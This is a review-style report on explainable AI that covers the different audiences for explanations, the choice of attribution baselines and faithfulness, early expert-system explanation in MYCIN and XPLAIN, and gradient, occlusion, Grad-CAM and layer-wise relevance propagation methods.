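# Explainable AI as a research field and the role of Shapley-value attribution in it

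## What explainable AI studies and the terms it uses

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops and studies ways to explain the outputs of AI systems to people. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) traces the subject back several decades to expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. Most current work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its own decision procedure from data, often one that nobody can interpret. For predictions from tabular data, such as credit records or hospital admissions, the usual technique divides the prediction among the inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of sharing out what a group has earned together. Researchers disagree about what these explanations are for and whether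 they do what users expect.

### A refused loan

*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) describes a bank that uses a neural network's predictions of credit risk to decide on loans. The network was trained on the FICO HELOC dataset, which contains anonymised loan applications from real homeowners. If the network predicts a high risk for an applicant and the bank refuses the loan, several people have reason to ask why, and they want to know different things.

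The applicant wants the main reasons for the refusal and a way to reverse it, which involves several questions. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* lists, among others, which factors would change the result, how a given factor would have to change, and how much that factor weighed compared with the rest. The factor that weighed most may not be one the applicant can change. A short credit history may weigh heavily, but the applicant can do nothing about it this year, while a smaller debt that hardly affected the score may be easy to pay off, and doing so may be just enough to reverse the decision.

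The loan officer makes the final decision and wants to know whether the model's recommendation is sound in this case. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, suggest that the officer look at similar past applicants. The web demo in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which accompanies the same IBM toolkit, shows the officer such customers and their repayment records. Comparisons like these would serve the applicant badly. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of a person told that the bank refused her because her credit score resembled someone else's, an explanation that might help an engineer but would give her little or nothing.

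The bank's engineer cares about a single refusal mostly as a sign of a possible fault in the model. She must make sure that the model works properly before the bank deploys it, and Arya and colleagues add that a developer may want to know where the model is more or less confident in order to improve it. The regulator wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law. An explanation of one refusal cannot settle that, because the reasons in each case may look unobjectionable even if the model treats one group of applicants worse than another across thousands of cases.

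Standards bodies have adopted this division of audiences. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) has separate clauses on the objectives of AI users, developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", meaning people in the applicant's position. Confalonieri and colleagues, however, found no clear agreement in the research literature on what an explanation is or what makes one good. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a field whose members pursue incompatible goals under one name.

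### Models, black boxes and explanations

A model is a function *f* that takes a list of inputs and returns an output. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit past cases. Each input, such as an income, a count of recent credit enquiries, a pixel or a word, is called a feature. If a bank applicant's features are *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), then *f*(*x*) is the score the bank acts on.

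A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. If the bank decides the loan with a large neural network, the model is a black box even to the bank's own engineers, who have access to every parameter, whereas a short checklist that the bank refuses to publish is a black box only to outsiders. Afroogh and colleagues treat opacity as relative to the observer, and distinguish what is opaque to developers, to domain experts and to ordinary users.

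An interpretable model is simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. The usual examples, listed in IEEE's *Explainable AI*, are linear and logistic regression with a modest number of features, shallow decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems. Size matters as much as type, since a reader can follow a decision tree with four questions but not one with four thousand. Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because what makes a model intelligible depends on the field. For structured data, she considers sparsity (the use of few features) a useful measure, citing the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven items at once.

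The alternative for a black box is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The method does not change the model, which is much of its appeal to a bank that already has a working system.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the decision to refuse this applicant, while a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model, which is what the regulator needs. Post hoc methods exist for both. A rule list provides both, because the full list is the global explanation and the rule that applied to a particular case is the local one.

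### Attribution and its baseline

Feature attribution is the most widely deployed family of local methods, according to IEEE. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its part in a prediction. The method needs a baseline, which is the reference input or reference data it compares the prediction with.

A made-up score shows how the two fit together. Suppose a bank starts every applicant at 60 points, adds 5 points for each thousand euros of monthly income and subtracts 4 for each credit enquiry in the past year. An applicant with an income of €3,000 and six enquiries gets 60 + 15 − 24 = 51 points. Take as the baseline an applicant with €4,000 and one enquiry, who gets 76. The difference to explain is −25. Income accounts for 5 × (3 − 4) = −5 of it and enquiries for −4 × (6 − 1) = −20. In general, for a model that is a weighted sum of its features, with weights *w*ᵢ and baseline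 values *b*ᵢ,

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ),

and each term of the sum is a natural choice for the attribution of one feature.

If the baseline is instead an applicant with an income of €2,000 and six enquiries, who scores 46, our applicant scores 5 points higher. Income accounts for all 5 points and the enquiries for none. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the attribution to the enquiries has changed from −20 to 0 because it now helps explain why she scored higher than a poorer applicant with the same record, instead of why she scored lower than a better-off applicant with a clean record.

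The choice of baseline is therefore part of any attribution, and an attribution without a stated baseline is hard to interpret. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" and to answer from knowledge of the domain. For images of handwritten digits, they used an all-black image, because black is the background. For DNA sequences, they either used the expected frequencies of the four letters or averaged the results over many shuffled copies of the sequence. A baseline can therefore be a single input or a set of inputs. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes a method that uses a set, in which the attributions divide up the difference between the prediction and the model's average output over the reference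 inputs. A bank could use all its past applicants as the reference set, or only those it approved, and the attributions would differ.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 practitioners and researchers what makes an explanation useful, and faithfulness was one of the main requirements.

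It is easy to confuse with agreement in outputs. Rudin illustrates the difference with models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history and do not use race. In her datasets, though, age and criminal history correlate with race, so that a simple imitation of the model could rely on race and still reproduce most of its predictions. Anyone who took the imitation for an explanation would conclude that the model had judged people by race, which would be false as a statement of what it computes. (Whether its predictions nonetheless fall more heavily on one group is a separate question, and a fair one.)

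A faithful explanation also does not have to be true of the world. The made-up score above subtracts 4 points for each credit enquiry. A faithful explanation includes that deduction, but the deduction is not evidence that enquiries make people default. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and IEEE warns that such explanations increase misplaced confidence.

Some definitions of explainable AI include a verdict on whether its methods are faithful. In their glossary, Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as working with a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance. They describe the second model as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a completely faithful one would show that the first model was never a black box. It seems better to define the field by what it attempts and to judge the faithfulness of each method by proof and experiment.

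### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts the literature into three positions. Some writers hold that interpretability comes first, and that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that an interpretable model may still fail to yield a valid explanation. A third group treats the words as synonyms. Arya and colleagues say in a footnote that they use them "fairly interchangeably", and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes the usual distinction but does not keep to it in the rest of the text.

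Those who distinguish explainability from interpretability define the terms differently. Of the 15 people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, seven considered the terms interchangeable. Ten said that explainability concerns a model's output, regardless of what happens inside the model, and ten said that interpretability concerns the model's inner workings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses these definitions in *AI RMF 1.0*, its framework for managing AI risks. There, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability refers to the meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose. In an earlier report (NIST, 2021), the institute argued that the two are distinct requirements for machine learning systems. Zhong instead distinguishes an observer's ability to make sense of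 something from the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it.

None of these proposals is generally accepted, so readers have to check how each author uses the terms. In this report, "explainable AI" and "XAI" refer to the whole field, and "interpretable" describes only a model simple enough to be its own explanation. The one exception is "mechanistic interpretability", the established name for research that reverse-engineers the complex internal computations of neural networks. An "explanation" is any account of an output that a method produces, good or bad.

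### The two-sensor alarm

The made-up bank score was easy to divide among its features because an enquiry lowers it by 4 points whatever the applicant earns. In most black boxes, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so it is not obvious what a feature's "part" in a prediction means. This difficulty appears even in a very small model.

An alarm has two sensors. Each reports 0 when it is quiet and 1 when it detects something, and the output of the alarm is

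*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂).

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an alarm rings when either of two sensors detects something, and both have detected something. The input to explain is (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and the output has risen from 0 to 1. The question is how much each sensor contributed to that rise.

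When both sensors are on and the alarm is ringing, switching off either one leaves it ringing. On this test neither sensor contributed anything, which leaves the whole rise from 0 to 1 unaccounted for. If both sensors start off, switching on either one raises the output to 1. Each sensor then seems to have contributed the full 1, and the contributions add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1. Assigning 1 to one sensor and 0 to the other would give the correct sum, but the formula treats the sensors identically, so there is no reason to favor either. Assigning ½ to each gives the correct sum and treats them equally, but switching a single sensor on or off doesn't change the output by ½ in any row of the table.

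The alarm example is a version of one from Shrikumar and colleagues, who drew a small neural network with the same behaviour to illustrate what they call saturation, where the output has reached its maximum and further input doesn't increase it. The alarm's formula equals 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), which a network can compute with a single hidden unit. Something similar happens with loans when an applicant has two defaults on record and either would have been enough for a refusal.

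Attribution methods fall into four families. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature. Perturbation methods alter or remove features and record how the output changes. Surrogate methods fit a simple model to imitate the complex one and derive the attributions from the simple model. Shapley-based methods average each feature's contribution to the prediction over all possible orders of adding the features.

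The families overlap. Dhaini and colleagues classify both LIME, the best-known surrogate method, and SHAP, the best-known Shapley-based method, as perturbation methods because both query the model on altered inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues' method passes a signal backwards through the network, much as a gradient computation does, but they present it as a fast approximation of Shapley values. The four families do not all give the same pair of numbers for the alarm.

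## Explanation in expert systems and early machine learning, 1970s to 2000s

Expert systems were easier to explain than the unreadable models that attribution methods are meant for, because people had written the rules and the program could print them. The best-known example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them.

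### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give rule 9 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The phrase stands for a certainty factor of 0.8, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if both conditions definitely hold.

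The program reasoned backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it took the rules that could conclude something about identity and checked their conditions. If a condition was unknown, establishing it became a new goal, which the program pursued through further rules or by asking the physician. Each question therefore came from a rule, and the program recorded its goals, rules and questions in a "history tree". The branch below is from Scott and colleagues' example, with the highest goal at the top.

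| Goal | How MYCIN pursued it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the organism | Rule 3 |
| Category of the organism | Rule 37 |
| Did the patient catch the infection in hospital? | Question 15 to the physician |

When question 15 appears, the physician types WHY. The program first restates this query to show how it was interpreted, then answers that the information will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, namely that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The remaining condition is that the infection did not begin in hospital. If that is also true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The answer ends with the rule's number, 37.

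A second WHY moves one row up the table. The program prints rule 3 and explains that the category is used to determine the identity. HOW moves down the table, from a conclusion to the rule or answer that supports it. When the physician asks how the program established that the organism was facultative, it cites rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asks how it established the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and refers to question 11.

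The history tree also recorded which rules had failed and at which clause, so the program could explain why it had not done something. In another session, a user asked whether MYCIN had considered that the patient might be taking steroids. It answered that rule 543 could have used this information, but the relevant clause was already known to be false. These explanations were faithful because the program translated them from the rules it had run.

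### From debugging aid to design goal

MYCIN's builders developed the idea for this exchange gradually, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project. Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At the weekly meetings the group realized that the same display in English would give physicians a partial justification for the program's questions. The group could translate the rules because they used a library of only 60 standard components, each with its own English template. This was the only explanation MYCIN could give when the first journal article on it appeared in 1973.

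The same year, Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that experts would need such a program to give its reasons in terms they understood, so that they could correct a wrong step or fact. The MYCIN group agreed and recognized that its RULE command fell short. Randall Davis renamed the command WHY, built the history tree so that a user could repeat WHY up to the top goal, and added HOW. By the second journal article, in 1975, explanation had become one of the main topics.

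The retrospective chapter gives five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, so they have to understand the advice and sometimes need persuading that it is right. Almost ten years after Gorry's essay, the group surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a consultation system. The survey does not show whether explanations helped physicians notice when MYCIN was wrong. The reasons for wanting explanations can also conflict, since an explanation that makes a bad recommendation more convincing succeeds as persuasion but fails on another count.

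### What GUIDON could not teach

The group had hoped the same explanations would educate students. GUIDON, a tutoring program, used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Its developer, Clancey, reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN's explanation facility could do surprisingly little for a student. He went through the rules and found that the people who wrote them had relied on knowledge they never wrote down.

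Some of the knowledge left out of the rules was medical. One rule tells the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule contains only the age and the prohibition. Without the reason, a student can't tell when to break the rule, as a doctor might to save a child from a fatal infection.

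MYCIN's rules also did not record its diagnostic strategy. Rule 543 concerns patients who have bacterial meningitis and take steroids. Its first clause is that the infection is meningitis and its third is that the meningitis is bacterial, so MYCIN settles the general question before the specific one. This is sensible diagnostic practice, but nothing in the rule marks the order as deliberate. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, and this was often the only reason one question came before another. A student who took the sequence of questions as a model of good diagnosis would therefore have been learning a partly arbitrary order.

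Clancey could not always fill the gaps by asking physicians, who often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. Explanations also had no natural stopping point, because a full account of the tetracycline rule soon involves the theory of chemical bonding. How much to include depends on the student's purpose and what she already knows. Clancey also points out that a justification can help someone remember a rule without being true. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis, although biologists had discredited the explanation.

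In addition to the problems with teaching, Clancey (1981) notes in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* that people who had not written the rules had difficulty modifying them.

### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey and his colleagues responded by rebuilding MYCIN's knowledge as a new system, NEOMYCIN, and writing out the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical knowledge. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version with 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" for carrying them out. None of the tasks or metarules refers to medicine. For example, one metarule applies when a piece of information is strongly associated with the hypothesis under consideration, and the program fills in the specific information and hypothesis during the consultation.

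In an example from Hasling and colleagues, a 42-year-old woman has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN prompts the user to say whether she has a fever. If the user enters WHY, the program prints that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, with which fever is strongly associated. If the user enters WHY at a later question about recent hospital stays, it prints that it is rounding out the diagnosis with a general look at her medical history. MYCIN would have printed a rule in both cases. The researchers' trials suggested that users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy. The researchers left the justification for the metarules themselves to future work.

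Swartout, at MIT, worked on the missing medical reasons in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). His test case was a program that adjusted doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered. They asked both how the program calculated something, which it could already explain, and why a step was reasonable, which it could not. If a user asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood, it replied that it was beginning therapy, that one step of this was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

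His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the digitalis program and recorded how it did so. It started from a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contained causal facts, for example that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis can each lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The domain principles were general methods, such as reducing the dose if a finding in the patient causes a danger that the drug also causes. XPLAIN searched the causal facts for findings that fit this pattern, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a dose-reduction step for each.

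When a user asked why the new program needed the potassium level, it could look up the principle behind the step and the facts that had matched it. It explained that low potassium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythm, that digitalis does the same, and that it would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low. When the user asked the same question about calcium, it gave a shorter explanation that pointed out the analogy with potassium. XPLAIN had rewritten major portions of the old program, but not all of it. This approach required somebody to supply the facts and principles in a form from which a computer could write the program, which is much more work than writing the program directly.

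### "Explainable AI" in an army training game

Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) use the label "Explainable AI (XAI)" in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, which describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that the University of Southern California and a commercial developer made for the US Army. The player is a captain who commands about 120 soldiers in urban combat. When he orders a platoon to clear a building, the game's AI splits the order into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, then splits the assault into floors and rooms. The player may then find it hard to see how a soldier's movement follows from the original order. The designers worried that players would think their orders had no effect or would blame the AI for their own mistakes.

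XAI was the name of a feature for reviewing a mission afterwards. The game logged what its AI did, and during the replay the player could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon: its mission, its progress, how it was organized, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left. The program answered by filling in sentence templates from the log. An early version also explained the behaviour of smaller units, but the designers removed these explanations, partly to keep the player's attention on the platoons and partly because they accurately showed behaviour that did not match army doctrine.

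The program could not say why soldiers should secure the perimeter before the assault, because the task descriptions gave the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Clancey had found the same gap two decades earlier. Van Lent and colleagues favoured deriving the behaviour from first principles, a remedy that resembles Swartout's. An army evaluation in 2003 found that 60% of soldiers thought the game had high training value, but its results included nothing about the XAI feature. Van Lent and colleagues do not claim to have coined the term XAI. They used it for explanations of behaviour programmed by hand, whereas DARPA, the US military research agency, later used it for a programme on explaining machine learning.

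### Models without authors

Clancey's group needed many hours with the original rule authors to work out what MYCIN's rules were for. A neural network has parameters instead of rules, so it has no rule authors to ask. Following MYCIN's approach and printing everything the network computed would produce a long list of multiplications and additions, faithful but of no use to a physician.

In the 1990s some researchers tried to recover readable rules from trained neural networks, an approach known as rule extraction. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that submits inputs to a network, records the outputs, and builds a decision tree that gives similar answers. Craven's doctoral thesis (1996) treats extraction as a learning problem in which the trained network supplies the answers to learn from, so the examples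 are not limited to the original data. Craven and Shavlik say that TREPAN, unlike earlier methods, is widely applicable and works well with large networks and many features. In this report's terms, the tree is a surrogate model and a global explanation.

Craven and Shavlik report that their trees had high "fidelity", meaning that the trees' outputs closely matched those of the networks they imitated. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, as the two-sensor alarm illustrates. The alarm adds its two sensor readings together, but a simple decision tree can reproduce its output perfectly by checking sensor 1 first and sensor 2 only if sensor 1 is off. When both sensors are on, this tree gives sensor 1 as the whole reason. A tree that checks sensor 2 first matches the alarm equally well but gives sensor 2 as the whole reason.

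TREPAN's developers also tried it on a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports that the extracted tree predicted as accurately as the network. That is a good result for TREPAN, but if the tree is as accurate and people can read it, a bank or trader could use it instead of the network and would have no black box to explain.

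### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians also considered whether accurate models have to be hard to read. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, distinguished two cultures in his profession. Members of the first assume that a particular kind of random process produced the data. A bank's statistician might assume that the probability of default follows a logistic regression, fit it to past loans, and use a coefficient to see how much an additional credit enquiry raises the risk. Horton writes in *Breiman's two cultures* that interpreting such parameters is at the core of this culture. Members of the second culture treat the process as unknown and look for an algorithm that predicts well.

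Breiman thought that statisticians had committed almost exclusively to the first culture, and that this had led to "irrelevant theory" and "questionable conclusions". Kass (2021) recounts in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman had watched computer scientists in the 1990s largely ignore traditional statistics and often succeed. His criticism matters for explanation because a coefficient is informative about borrowers only if the assumed model is roughly right. But a bank that switches to an algorithm for better predictions may lose the coefficients and have nothing to replace them.

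In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says that her approach belongs to neither of Breiman's two cultures and that causality, simplicity and accuracy are achievable without the limitations that worried him. Much of the work on explanation after 2001, however, accepted black-box models and looked for ways to explain their individual predictions.

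## Gradient, perturbation and surrogate methods, 2008 to 2016

In the late 2000s, the standard tools for ranking a model's features by importance gave one ranking for the whole dataset. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) noted in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* that such a ranking does not explain any particular prediction, and that decision trees were the only classifiers that came with an explanation for each one. Between 2008 and 2016, researchers developed several methods that score each feature for a single prediction, using different definitions of its contribution.

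### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest approach is to take a feature away and record how the prediction changes. Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, proposed a version of it for classifiers in general. A trained model expects a value for every feature, so removing one requires a substitute. Retraining the model without the feature would avoid the problem, but the retraining would have to be repeated for each feature, and the result would be an explanation of a different model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe the alternative, which is to replace the feature's value with other values it could have taken and average the predictions:

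contribution of feature *i* = *f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x* with *x*ᵢ replaced).

The substitute can also be a single baseline value. In the made-up bank score, resetting only the applicant's enquiries from six to the baseline of one raises her score from 51 to 71, and resetting only her income to €4,000 raises it to 56. The enquiries therefore get −20 and income gets −5, as before. Removing features one at a time is exact for any model in which the features' effects add up.

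Hiding one input at a time fails on the two-sensor alarm. Each test leaves the other sensor on, which is enough to keep the alarm ringing, so both sensors get a contribution of 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko make the same point with the logical expression (1 OR 1), which is still 1 when either value is hidden.

The error is reversed if the alarm rings only when both sensors are on. Removing either sensor then silences the alarm, so each gets a contribution of 1, and the contributions add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1. One-at-a-time removal therefore gives too little credit to features that can replace each other and too much to features that have an effect only together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed testing every subset of the features instead, which leads to the Shapley value.

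Changing one pixel of an image rarely affects a network's output, so it makes more sense to remove larger regions. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a photograph to find out which ones a network needed to classify it. Their networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filters across the whole image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the procedure, known as occlusion. A grey square moves across the image in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom. At each step the network processes the altered image, and the change in its activations becomes one cell of a heat map. Zhou and colleagues later used a patch of random pixels instead of a grey one. In genomics, researchers have applied the same idea to DNA sequences by introducing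 virtual mutations one position at a time.

Occlusion needs no knowledge of the network's internals, but it is slow. If the square is placed at 20 positions across and 20 down, the network has to run 400 times for one explanation. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice in an image. In a photograph of two dogs, covering either one may leave the score for "dog" almost unchanged, in which case the heat map will show little importance at either dog.

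### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient method uses the slope of the model's output at the input it is explaining. The gradient is a list with one entry per feature, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature *i* changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a classifier with two classes, Baehrens and colleagues defined the explanation of a case *x*₀ as the gradient of *p*, the probability that the model assigns to the positive class:

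η(*x*₀) = ∇*p*(*x*) at *x* = *x*₀.

A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability, and the size of the entry measures how strongly.

Some classifiers return only a label, without a probability, so they have no useful gradient. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth surrogate to the labels that the classifier had assigned and took the surrogate's gradient. On handwritten twos and eights, the surrogate disagreed with the classifier on only 2% of the test images. However, this method has the same weakness as TREPAN's trees, because two classifiers that assign the same labels get exactly the same explanation, even if they work very differently inside.

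Their largest application was in drug discovery. They trained a model to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic had positive gradients. Five substructures known to reduce toxicity had an average rank of 138 out of 142 in descending order of mean gradient. One toxic substructure, the epoxide, had almost no influence when the compound was a steroid. Chemists knew of this exception, but a single ranking for all compounds would have hidden it. Because this model did output probabilities, the gradients described it exactly, so their agreement with chemistry is mainly evidence that the model had learned some of the known chemistry.

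A gradient is a rate rather than a contribution. In the bank score, the gradient is +5 per thousand euros and −4 per enquiry for every applicant, even one with no enquiries. Multiplying each rate by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the contributions of −5 and −20. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input itself, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to using a baseline of zero.

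Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They began with a linear model, in which a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a reasonable measure of its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near a given image *I*₀ a linear function approximates its score *S*:

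*S*(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀.

The weights *w* are the gradient. Each colour pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value. Displayed as an image, these values form a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. Computing the map is very fast because it takes only one pass of backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training.

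The bright pixels in a saliency map tended to lie on the object, so Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to enter a 2013 competition for locating objects. They had to extend the bright region using colour, because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose method, unlike theirs, learned from training images with marked object locations.

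For the alarm, the gradient gives both sensors 0. At the input (1, 1), the readings sum to 2, well above the limit of 1, so lowering sensor 1 from 1 to 0.99 lowers the sum to 1.99 and leaves the output at 1. The slope would be 1 if the sum were below 1, but the gradient is computed only at the input. One-at-a-time removal also gave two zeros, but it made a full-sized change to one sensor, whereas the gradient covers only tiny changes. The gradient would still be 0 for both sensors if the output rose gradually until the sum reached 1.5, because the input would still be on the flat part.

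Baehrens and colleagues recognized that the gradient can be zero for a case in the middle of a cluster, where the classifier is most certain. If the probability peaks at that point, second derivatives can still show which feature matters, though not in which direction. If the probability is flat over a whole region, they write, the gradient offers no meaningful explanation.

Gradients can also change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs max(0, *x* − 10). The gradient multiplied by the input is 0 when *x* is just below 10 and slightly more than 10 when *x* is just above 10, although the output is still close to 0. Two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs can therefore receive very different explanations.

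### Grad-CAM

Saliency maps are detailed, but they often fail to distinguish one class from another. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, a refined gradient method produces nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Their own method produces a less detailed map that is specific to the class.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer of the network instead of at the pixels. The units there respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, and they still record where in the image the pattern occurred. The output of the layer is a stack of grids called feature maps, with one grid *A*ᵏ for each pattern *k*. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score *y* with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages over the map's *Z* cells:

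αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.

The number αₖ is the weight of pattern *k* for the class. The method then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets any negative result to zero:

*L* = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ).

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative cells because they probably belong to other classes. Maps that kept these cells sometimes highlighted more than the object. For the networks the researchers used, *L* is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to cover the photograph. Such a coarse grid can show where the cat is, but not which of its features made the network choose "tiger cat". To show those features, the researchers multiplied the map by a detailed gradient map.

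Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its maps resembled occlusion maps but took a small fraction of the computation. On a standard test of locating objects, its error for the network's first guess was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for Simonyan and colleagues' maps on the same network. This test measures faithfulness only if the network uses the object itself to classify the image. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and score badly. Researchers later tested more directly whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned.

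### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed dividing a classifier's output among the input pixels. In a linear model, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* explains, feature *i* contributes *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ to the score, and that product is its share. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) extends this to networks by making the same division at every layer, from the output back to the input.

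Suppose a unit *j* has received an amount of relevance *R*ⱼ from the layer above. LRP hands this amount down to the units that feed into *j*, in proportion to what each contributed to *j*'s activation. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i*, then

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the units *k* that feed into *j*. If one unit supplied 3 of the 4 units of activation and another supplied 1, the first gets three quarters of the relevance. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls the guiding idea a conservation principle, because the relevances in every layer add up to the same total, the score for the class. At the input, positive relevance counts for the class and negative relevance against it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used such maps, in red and blue, for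 networks that classify images of tissue.

When positive and negative contributions cancel, the denominator can come close to zero, and the shares then become very large. A common fix is to add a small constant to the denominator. Other types of layer have other rules, so a user has to choose among them. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, the original rules without such fixes give the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, up to a scaling factor.

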